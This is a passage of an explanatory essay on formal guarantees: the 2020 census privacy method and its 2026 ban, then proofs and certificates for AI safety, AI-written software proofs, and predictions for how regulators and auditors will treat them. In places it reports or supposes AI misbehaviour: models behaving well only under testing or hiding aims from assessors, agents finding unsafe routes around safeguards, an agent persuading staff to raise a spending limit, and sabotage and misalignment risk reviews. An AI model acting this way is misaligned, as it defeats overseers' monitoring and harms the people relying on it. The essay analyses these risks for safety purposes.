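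The average error is about 1.3 people, whatever the size of the count. That is trivial for a city but almost a fifth of the seven people on this block. Privacy loss also adds up across publications, so ten such figures about the same person could shift the attacker's odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An agency that publishes many tables must therefore add more noise to each or accept a weaker guarantee.

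The Bureau accepted a much weaker guarantee. For the data that states use to draw voting districts, it set a total ε of 19.61, under a slightly looser version of the definition. Since e^19.61 is over 300 million, the theorem by itself rules out very little, though a realistic attack would learn far less than this upper bound allows. Damien "Ted" Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, writes that the Bureau set the parameters to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to provide "rock-solid provable guarantees". He says the Bureau preferred differential privacy because, among the options that stopped the attack, this one damaged the statistics least.

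### How data users, states and courts responded

The Census Bureau introduced the change poorly to users of its data. In July 2018 it asked them which tables they used without saying that it was preparing a new privacy method, as Bouk and boyd describe in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*. The Bureau's chief scientist announced the plan a month later.

Desfontaines writes that the new figures for small places were less accurate than those from 2010, and that the errors were now impossible to ignore. Swapping had also altered the data, but the Bureau had kept the details secret, so many researchers had treated the published counts as exact. Boyd and Sarathy argue in *Differential Perspectives* (2026, first published in 2022) that the change exposed limits that census data had always had, and so weakened trust in both the data and the Bureau. They criticise researchers who tested the new system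 against the old counts as if those were the truth. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, who ran such a test, defend it in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2023) on the grounds that people who draw districts or allocate money need to know how a new method changes their decisions, even if the old counts also contained errors.

The Census Bureau added noise to the figures used to draw districts within states, but not to the state population totals that determine seats in Congress. Alabama sued over the method in March 2021, with the backing of sixteen other states. The U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) records that the plaintiffs argued the method violated the Census Act and asked the judges to block it. In June the judges refused. They dismissed several claims because the plaintiffs lacked standing or had sued too early, according to a timeline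 by the American Redistricting Project. TribLive's *Census Bureau dodges challenge to controversial privacy tool* reports that the judges let the claims about the Bureau's decision-making go ahead. Alabama withdrew the case in September, so no court issued a final ruling on whether the method was lawful.

### The 2026 ban

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order dated 4 June, ended the experiment for new publications by forbidding the Bureau from adding random values to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead make its figures coarser, for example by rounding, or withhold them as a last resort. The order took effect immediately, without public comment.

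In an earlier brief on the 2020 census, the U.S. Census Bureau had called differential privacy "the best science available". Two months after the order, its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) called the ban "a positive shift" and cited concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Neither document points to a mistake in the mathematics. The ban also covers swapping, the method used in 2010, so the Bureau can't return to it. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen compare the new rules to the standards of 1980.

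The ban may not make the figures more accurate. Rounding to the nearest ten produces an average error of 2.5, about twice that of the noise in the example, although the noise would be greater if many tables shared the same ε. Rounding can also reveal a single person. If someone moves in and a count rises from 14 to 15, the published figure jumps from 10 to 20.

*Explaining Department Administrative Order* (Association of Public Data Users, 2026) notes that even critics of the 2020 method worry about the ban, and that the ban has indefinitely delayed one-year results from a major annual survey. Accounts of a public meeting with Bureau officials in August conflict. *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that officials confirmed the loss of entire datasets, while *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports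 that no data products would end. Officials denied a political motive, but outside experts and advocacy groups suspect one. If the ban was politically motivated, it is weaker evidence about how ordinary users respond to a guarantee.

### What the accepted proofs had in common

| | Line 14 | Airbus unit proof | 2020 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved property | The program meets its B specification | Each function meets its contract | One person's record has a limited effect on the results |
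| Who could accept the proof | RATP | Certification authorities | The Bureau, until its department overruled it |
| What had to stay stable | The control system | The software design, between major changes | The rules for publishing data |
| Main cost to users | None that passengers would notice | None that passengers would notice | Less accurate figures for small places |

All three specifications were narrow. Engineers proved properties that they could write down exactly, and used tests and reviews to check the rest. They did not try to prove that a metro line was safe or that an aircraft would not crash. A narrow specification was not enough for the census, because it left out accuracy, which users cared about most.

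Someone with both the authority and the expertise also had to accept the proofs. RATP, as buyer and operator, had both. In aviation, Airbus first had to persuade the authorities individually, and DO-333 then turned that permission into a general rule. The Census Bureau had the expertise, but the Commerce Department had the final authority and different priorities.

Stability matters because proofs take much more work to set up than to repeat. Dassault's month of preparation is worthwhile only if the software keeps its basic design for several releases. Differential privacy does not depend on a fixed dataset, but users need time to learn to work with noisy data, and the Census Bureau had used it for only one census before the ban.

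In all these cases an institution accepted a proof. Projects that failed to win acceptance are harder to find, so the features these cases share may not explain why they succeeded. The difference in who was left worse off is at least as striking as those shared features. In trains and aircraft, proofs replaced tests that the manufacturers would otherwise have paid for. In the census, the guarantee protected the people who had answered the questions but disadvantaged those who used the results. Response-adaptive randomisation can similarly set the interests of a trial's own patients against those of later ones.

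## What formal safety guarantees for AI prove, and where they are used

The proofs behind line 14 and the Airbus jets concerned programs that engineers wrote line by line. An AI model such as Anthropic's Claude is a neural network, a formula with billions of numbers set by training on data, and nobody can write down in advance what it should do for every input. Some researchers nevertheless want to prove that whole AI systems are safe in the world, which nobody has done for a general-purpose model. Others prove narrower properties, for example that slightly altering a photograph can't change the label a network gives it, or that a program can't crash.

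### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the ambitious version of formal safety guarantees "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. They argue that tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A model could also behave well only when it detects that someone is testing it.

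Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which is a proof or a bound of the form

Pr(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ δ

where δ is zero for a complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing and automated attacks on the model fall between 1 and 5. The authors count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

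### From specification to certificate

Self-driving cars are one of their examples, and a much simplified version with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. The specification is that the car must never hit a stationary obstacle in its lane. According to the world model, the brakes take up to half a second to act and then reduce the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. The sensor measures distances to within a metre. At a speed of v metres per second, the car therefore needs

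D(v) = 0.5v + v²/10

metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, that is 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The AI that drives may be a neural network that nobody understands. A simple monitor checks each of its commands and passes it on only if the car would still have D(v) metres to spare afterwards, plus one metre for sensor error. Otherwise the monitor brakes. Engineers then prove that

enough room now, and the monitor follows its rule ⇒ enough room after the next command

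This is the same pattern as the invariant on line 14. If the car starts with enough room, it can always stop in time, whatever the AI commands. The certificate is a proof of this that a computer can check. The guarantee depends on at least five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The brakes take off 5 metres per second every second | On ice they take off 1, and the car needs 210 metres to stop |
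| The sensor is accurate to within a metre | It misses a pale lorry against a bright sky |
| The obstacle stands still | A cyclist pulls out of a side road |
| The monitor's computer follows its program | A hardware fault corrupts a number |
| The specification covers every crash that matters | The car brakes hard and the one behind hits it |

The proof would still be correct after any of these crashes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the car to check its assumptions as it drives and to switch to a more cautious backup when one fails. For example, the car could assume weaker brakes when a thermometer shows that the temperature is near freezing. This works only for assumptions that a sensor can check.

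The car is also an easy case because the physics of braking is simple. Another example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that diagnoses patients and recommends treatment. Its world model would have to describe the human body. Engineers can't write such a model by hand, so the paper discusses having AI write it for experts to audit, or learning many possible models from data and weighting each by its probability.

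They also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a one in 1,000 chance of error, the chance of completing every step without error is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps without error requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

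Dalrymple also set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. In 2024 it planned to build tools for writing world models and specifications, develop AI that could use them, and test the results in areas such as energy. General AI models then became much better at writing proofs, and in 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a separate laboratory for the specialised AI and concentrated on the tools. The programme has paid for research and early software, but it doesn't appear to have produced a certificate for any general-purpose model.

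### Certified robustness and its radius

Small changes to a photograph, too faint for people to notice, can make a neural network mislabel it. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to rule this out for changes up to a certain size. Their method, randomised smoothing, takes a vote. A computer makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, and has the network label them all. The most common label wins. If that label has a share p of the votes, and p is more than half, then no change to the original smaller than

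R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. With σ at 0.5 and 99% of the vote, R is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original photograph and one around the altered version. If the alteration has size d, the clouds lie a distance d apart and largely overlap when d is small. In the worst case, the winner's share falls from p to

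Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

An alteration of size 0.5 lowers the 99% share to 91% at worst. The worst-case share falls to one half only when d equals R. The computer cannot count the votes of all possible noisy copies, so it estimates p from a sample, typically of 100,000. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at one in a thousand.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The smoothed network labelled 49% of the test photographs correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The radius limits the size of the change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to about 150,000 colour values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who spread a change of 0.5 evenly could alter each value by only 0.0013, about a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.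 A sticker on a road sign is a far bigger change. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so it can apply to a wrong label.

Randomised smoothing works on large networks because it uses only their outputs, but it has to run the network thousands of times for each answer. Exact proofs about a network's inner calculations are feasible mainly for small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 artificial neurons each, designed for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Both approaches remain mostly in research, and there is little public evidence that companies use either in consumer products.

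### Bounds on the probability of failure

A probabilistic bound puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, but doesn't rule out failure. The simplest kind comes from testing. If a system failed once in 1,000 uses, it would pass 3,000 independent tests only 5% of the time. After 3,000 clean tests, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car with a million safe miles probably fails less than once in a million miles. Saying so with 95% confidence would take three million safe miles.

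The calculation assumes that future use resembles the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. The assumption fails badly when someone is searching for inputs that cause harm. The number of tests required also grows quickly as the bound gets smaller. To bound the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion per use, a developer would need three billion tests without a catastrophe.

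Another way to get a bound, which Bengio favours, is to weigh several theories about the world. Suppose that, given the data, a theory in which an action causes harm once in 10,000 times has a 99% probability, and a theory in which it causes harm half the time has a 1% probability. The average risk is about 0.5%, nearly all of it from the unlikely theory. A more cautious rule would use the worst theory that is still plausible, which puts the risk at 50%, and forbid the action. Both bounds depend on the true theory, or one close to it, being among those considered.

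Engineers have long used test-based bounds for ordinary machines, but bounds based on a list of theories are still a research proposal for advanced AI.

### Software proofs written by AI

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the start-up Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the team turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not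 establish this, because there are about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs of 20 bytes alone.

We can rely on these proofs without trusting Claude because a separate program, Rocq, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits AI because the checker rejects any nonsense from the model, which then tries again.

The usual comparison is with seL4, the small core of an operating system, which took experts 20 person-years to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's argument, gives the size of that proof. The table shows how different the two projects are.

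| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Proved property | The code does exactly what its specification requires | The program doesn't crash on inputs under 64 MB |
| Amount of code | 8,700 lines | 239 compiled test programs |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Effort | 20 person-years | A few weeks, with AI |

The property proved for seL4 is much stronger than the one Claude proved, which is only that the program never crashes. A calculator that always shows zero would also satisfy that property. Comparing the effort behind the two proofs therefore overstates the gain, though the gain is still very large.

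The 180 million lines come from OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion, but OpenNET's average of 600,000 lines per program fits the smaller figure. OpenNET adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard, which is closer to the seL4 result.

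The proofs assume that each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V chip, under a simplified model of Linux. Most laptops and servers use other chips, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions that most people run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete program on x86, the chip design in most PCs, which is harder to model than RISC-V. The proof covers only one program so far, but its makers intend the method to be reusable.

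Some companies already use such proofs on software that handles money. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes AI agents' work on a trading platform at Bullish, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its engineers had been relying on 26 unproved statements about the part that keeps the platform's computers in agreement. The agents eliminated all 26 in 17 hours. The project also exposed four bugs, one of which could have multiplied a charge by a trillion. The proofs used several proof languages, and people still had to vouch that a statement in one language meant the same as its counterpart in another.

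Making proofs easier to produce removes only one obstacle to wider use of formal verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists two others. Old programming languages such as COBOL may lack the precise definitions that a proof needs, and organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that the world is too complicated to model, especially when people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model include everything a person might do, and that the system be required to be safe in every case. This avoids predicting what people will do, but it can forbid almost every action. In the car example, if a pedestrian two metres ahead might step off the kerb at any moment, the car would have to go no faster than about 9 km/h to be certain of stopping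 in time.

The paper also argues that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out a complicated plan against humanity. This argument is weak because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every action the system might take. Humans may also be unable to audit the system's own world model.

The best reply from proponents of these guarantees is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A developer who relies on tests also assumes that the tests resemble real use, often without writing that down. The list of assumptions for the car is useful even to someone who doubts the guarantee, because it shows what to check. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the reply gives no reason to expect a usable model of an economy or a patient's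 body soon.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A specification can omit something important, as the one for the census method omitted accuracy. For general-purpose AI, it may be impossible to write a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the share of answers that reviewers flag, may stop tracking harm once developers train a system to score well on it.

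AI can write specifications too, but it can make mistakes that are hard to spot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how researchers asked a model to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model's version restricted x to whole numbers, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable, and a proof checker would accept a proof of it.

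Tolmach and Klaus cite other studies with similar results. In one, 89.5% of an AI's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the computer's checks, but only 60.5% expressed the intended mathematics. In another, leading models' descriptions of real software scored almost 100% on grammar and about 46% on agreement with the code. Both work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still needed, but the figures come from other researchers.

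More encouragingly, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. Those problems were short, self-contained programming exercises with clear descriptions, which are much easier to specify than a large program or a chatbot's conduct. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ. They recommend specifying the whole system where its parts are hard to describe. For a self-driving car, nobody can define exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car hits nothing" is easier to state.

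Verification teams can also publish the assumptions behind their proofs, which lets outsiders judge the guarantees without reading the proofs. The Ethereum Foundation has done this for proofs about SP1, a system that lets others check that a program ran correctly. The proofs assume that the proof checker is correct and that the team translated the official RISC-V description correctly. They also rely on less usual assumptions about memory and some lookup tables.

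### Verified code around an unverified model

Even a perfect proof about software may reveal little about an AI model. A developer could prove that the program running a neural network never crashes and performs every multiplication correctly. The network could still deceive a user, because its behaviour comes from the numbers it learned, and those numbers have no specification. An AI model wrote the proofs about 123 libraries, but they concern the libraries' code rather than the model's behaviour.

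Supporters reply that verified software can limit what a model is able to do, as the monitor did for the car. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked the field's needs with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, and placed formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The aim of this verification is to block specific actions, such as sending out data without permission. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that could profit from this recommendation.

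This reply is convincing for actions that pass through a gate and that someone can define exactly. Suppose an AI agent pays a firm's bills through a verified program that allows at most £1,000 a day. The proof guarantees the limit, however clever or badly trained the agent is, as long as the agent has no other route to the money. It doesn't show that the payments go to honest suppliers. A gate also doesn't help much when the danger is in what the model writes, for example when it persuades an employee to raise the limit.

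### What developers and evaluators rely on instead

For the behaviour of the models themselves, developers rely on tests, monitoring and written arguments that the risk is low. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which followed a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of the leading AI companies, describes the limits of these methods. It acknowledges that current science can't cover every risk from AI. Benchmarks miss much of the complexity of real use, and tests of a model's values can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment. The document treats precise measurement of risk as an open research problem, and its definition of verification accepts qualitative justifications as well as guarantees.

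METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's written arguments. To review the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, METR (2026) drew on the company's reports, outside research and its own tests, including an estimate of the length of software tasks the model could complete. Anthropic also supplied unpublished material. Such a review is an expert judgement based on several kinds of evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in that area.

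In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that estimate in October 2026, in "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report". METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. That reason weakens as models become more capable, whereas the proof about the payment limit doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

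## What the clinical-trial record predicts for AI safety guarantees

Few trialists used response-adaptive randomisation (RAR), even though rules that provably give more patients the better treatment should have appealed to them. Institutions that judge AI risk may likewise make little use of a safety limit that holds however capable a model becomes, despite its obvious appeal. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares AI safety research with clinical research, where trials can't cover every kind of patient but agreed standards still make claims about treatments easier to challenge. Nobody seems to have used the history of RAR to forecast how institutions will treat proofs about AI. Except where a source is named, the comparisons and predictions below are inferences from that history, which contains few cases.

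### Obstacles that fit AI

Adapting a trial mostly helps its own patients, while sponsors and regulators want a reliable answer for everyone treated later. Some AI guarantees avoid this conflict. A proof that an agent can't send out customer records helps the customers, the company selling the agent and the auditor reviewing it. The company has less reason to pay for a proof that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, because that proof would mostly help people who never deal with the company.

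The conflict is sharper when a guarantee makes the product worse, as it did for users of the 2020 census. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing what AI agents may do. In one study of agents that handled transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. No company could sell an agent with that record. This is a single result, however, and the review gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest rating on GRADE, a scale that medical reviewers use for the certainty of evidence.

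Time trends have a close counterpart in AI, because people change how they use a system. Suppose tests show that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 ordinary requests and to one in 100 requests of some rarer kind. If the rarer kind makes up 1% of use, the overall rate is about one in 5,000. If it grows to 20%, the rate rises to about one in 480, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A bound based on the earlier mix of requests would then be too low by a factor of about ten.

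A proof that covers every input doesn't have this problem. The verified payment limit from the earlier example holds whichever bills arrive, unless someone later gives the agent a credit card that bypasses it. Analysts can often adjust a trial's results for a trend afterwards, because they know when each patient joined. A later analysis can't undo an agent's spending, so the firm has to notice the broken assumption before the agent spends the money.

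Readers of an RAR trial must trust simulations and software that few of them can inspect. A machine-checked proof requires less trust, but an assessor must still judge whether it proves the right statement and whether the company runs the program it verified. For AI, most of the difficulty is in checking the specification. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, AI models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language.

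An early failure could also damage trust. The Michigan ECMO trial gave RAR a bad name even though the treatment worked, because doctors couldn't agree on what the evidence showed. The AI equivalent might be a product that its maker advertises as provably safe but that injures someone because an assumption was false, and few people would care that the theorem was correct. But such a case need not end the whole approach. The "proven" microprocessor VIPER led to a lawsuit in 1991, yet in 1998 Paris opened metro line 14 with software that engineers had proved correct.

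### Differences that could change the outcome

RAR had to compete with an established way of running and analysing trials. Paneth, Joyner and Casadevall (2022), in *The fossilization of randomized clinical trials*, argue that the randomised trial became so dominant that some people saw other evidence as unusable. RAR is also randomised, but it often needs a different analysis from the one researchers habitually used. *From Inference to Ritual* cites a 1965 complaint by Bradford Hill that some editors returned articles because they lacked significance tests.

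AI has no equivalent standard. A proof would be compared with benchmarks and simulated attacks whose users admit their weaknesses, so it may be easier to justify than RAR was. This advantage may not last. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) think it likely, though not proven, that once rules accept simple tests as evidence, later rules will do the same. This pattern is consistent with the Executive Office of the President's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which, according to a machine-generated summary, includes classified benchmarking of AI models among its measures.

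People dissatisfied with existing tests won't necessarily turn to formal proof, because there are other new alternatives. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had the aim. They propose letting assessors measure the network's internal activity, which can reveal some deception but provides no mathematical proof.

AI also lacks a long-established licensing body, except in regulated uses such as medical devices. The FDA had approved over 800 devices with AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for a similar approval system for the most advanced models. Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the FDA, argued that same year that simply copying drug approval would suit these models poorly, partly because the product and its possible harms are hard to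 define. Where there is no licensing body, a developer can adopt a new guarantee without permission, or ignore it. Investigators in publicly funded trials had much of the same freedom and rarely chose RAR.

Competition makes voluntary adoption harder. Navaie treats stricter standards of evidence as a coordination problem in which the first to adopt them is at a disadvantage. In a pilot check of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited outside verification of its central claim. Delay can also be expensive. If a new model would earn $500 million a month more than the one it replaces, a proof that delays its release by a month costs the developer $500 million, while one that delays it by a day costs about $17 million.

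AI is shortening that delay, as the proofs about 123 software libraries showed. Easy simulation was not enough to make RAR common, because a trial team still had to build a live system and persuade readers to accept the analysis. AI can do more of the work for proofs than simulation did for RAR, since it can also repair the bugs that a proof exposes and redo the proof when the software changes. It helps less with other barriers. Gekker and colleagues warn that cost and problems of distribution, integration and organisational capacity can delay security measures even where a technical fix exists.

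Unlike a disease, a capable AI system might look for gaps in the rules, and so might a person attacking it. In the chatbot example, an attacker who discovers the rarer kind of request can send only that kind, which raises the rate of dangerous answers to one in 100. An agent with a spending limit of £1,000 a day might, without breaking any rule, sign a contract that commits the firm to pay £50,000 next year. The nearest parallel in trials is a recruiter who guesses which treatment the next patient will be assigned.

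This difference makes proofs more valuable, since an attacker will search for whatever the tests missed. It also makes an incomplete specification more dangerous than it would be for a train.

### What a proof earns under current rules

The European Commission can now request information about general-purpose models, obtain access to them and order recalls. *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date these powers take effect. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. They can comply by following a voluntary code, whose *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers the most advanced models. The table shows what a developer with a formal proof would gain under this chapter.

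| Task | What a proof would change |
|---|---|
| Choosing safeguards | "High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" are one of eight examples |
| Estimating risk | Little, since a label such as "moderate" is as acceptable as a proved bound |
| Evaluating the model | The example methods are mostly tests and simulations, and proof is not among them |
| Checking the safeguards | The developer must still assess them under attack |
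| Arranging outside evaluation | No exemption for a proof |
| Justifying the release | The developer must say when its justification would stop holding, and a proof's list of assumptions helps to answer that |

The drafters exempt some models from outside evaluation. One way for a developer to qualify is to show that its model is similar to one already accepted and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A weak model can therefore qualify without a proof, even though a more capable model with one can't. This is reasonable if the proof covers only part of the risk, as any proof about a general-purpose model would today. It also gives developers a regulatory reason to run benchmarks but almost none to write proofs.

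Under one of the code's opening principles, alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently deserve recognition and consideration for wider use. A developer could cite this principle when negotiating with the Commission to accept a proof, much as Airbus negotiated with aviation authorities before they had general guidance. The Commission would need staff who could judge the specification. In their statement on the code, the experts who chaired its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

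In the United States, the companies will choose their own auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. These promises implement an accord they signed with the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

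According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord doesn't define who may audit, what counts as independence or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter definitions, but the lack of definitions matters for proofs as well. An auditor could accept a proof of a trivial property, or refuse to consider a good proof, and satisfy the accord either way. Desai praises a new service that combines an established type of security audit with tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. If other auditors follow that model, they will start from checklists and tests.

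One of the promised controls would suit formal methods. The companies are to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Verified permission software could guarantee something close to this if someone lists the systems a model may use and the model cannot bypass the software.

Seth and Sankarapu report that California's SB-53 kept an earlier, vetoed bill's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped its requirement that third parties determine whether a model was safe. Neither SB-53, as they describe it, nor the White House accord nor the European code has a provision like the one in DO-333, which lets a proof replace another form of evidence for aircraft software.

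### Predictions that could fail

The probabilities below are rough judgements, but each prediction comes with an outcome that would refute it.

The first proof that a regulator or outside auditor publicly accepts as evidence for the safety of a general-purpose AI system will probably (about a 90% chance) concern software around the model, such as the program that controls an agent's permissions. The sociologist Everett Rogers argued that people adopt an innovation sooner if it fits what they already do and they can try it on a small scale. Verifying a permission program meets both conditions, since companies already limit what software can access and can verify one component at a time. It would also meet a recognised need, because the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. The prediction would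 be wrong if a regulator or auditor first accepted a proof about the network's own behaviour, such as a bound on how often it gives dangerous advice.

Companies will also use simple guarantees more than ambitious ones. Cancer researchers adopted the simple BOIN design much faster than the continual reassessment method, and trialists preferred group sequential designs to Wald's more efficient test. For AI agents, the simple options are spending limits and lists of permitted actions, while the ambitious one is a certificate based on a mathematical model of the world. Dantas and colleagues find that monitoring agents as they act is the most mature way to enforce safety rules. In one study of household agents, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65%, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

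The comparison with BOIN is imperfect because BOIN saved statisticians' time, and AI can make complicated methods easy to run. But people still have to understand what a proof guarantees, so simplicity should matter more for specifications than for proofs. The prediction fails if, by the end of 2030, at least two of the six companies in the White House accord rely on a world-model certificate to release a general-purpose agent. The chance of that is perhaps 5%.

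Assessors are likely to adopt guarantees that help with their duties and protect them from visible mistakes. Drug regulators, for example, ask companies to report an adaptive design's type I error but not how many trial patients get the better treatment. Carpenter's history of the FDA offers an explanation. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* summarises his finding that the agency's authority rests on its reputation as well as the law, which makes it cautious in high-profile cases. *Perceptions of Regulatory Decision-Making for New Drugs* similarly lists avoiding observable errors as a feature of drug approval.

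Auditors will probably add proofs to tests well before they let proofs replace tests. If an auditor waives tests because of a proof and the system then fails, everyone can see the mistake, whereas ignoring a sound proof costs the developer some money and few people notice. In aviation, a 1992 standard allowed developers to add proofs to tests, but the supplement explaining how to replace tests with proofs came 19 years later, in 2011.

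The historian Theodore Porter's work suggests why AI assessors might move faster. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that officials turn to strict numerical rules largely when outsiders distrust their personal judgement. *On the virtues and disadvantage of quantification for democratic life*, which he wrote later, describes the randomised trial as a "social technology" shaped by political and social demands as well as by science. Auditors chosen and paid by AI companies will face plenty of distrust, and a result that anyone can recheck by computer might protect them better than an expert opinion.

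Carpenter's argument seems the stronger of the two here, because a checker can't confirm that the specification covers everything that could go wrong. There is perhaps an 85% chance that neither the EU nor the US government will exempt a general-purpose model from outside testing because its developer has a proof, up to the end of 2029. The explanation based on duty would look weak if auditors under the accord accepted proofs about fairness or user privacy before they accepted any about unauthorised access, which the companies have specifically promised to control.

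A mandate or a serious accident will probably change practice more than a better theorem will. BOIN spread quickly only after the FDA endorsed it, although better software may also have helped. An authority can also remove a guarantee, as the Commerce Department did with the census method.

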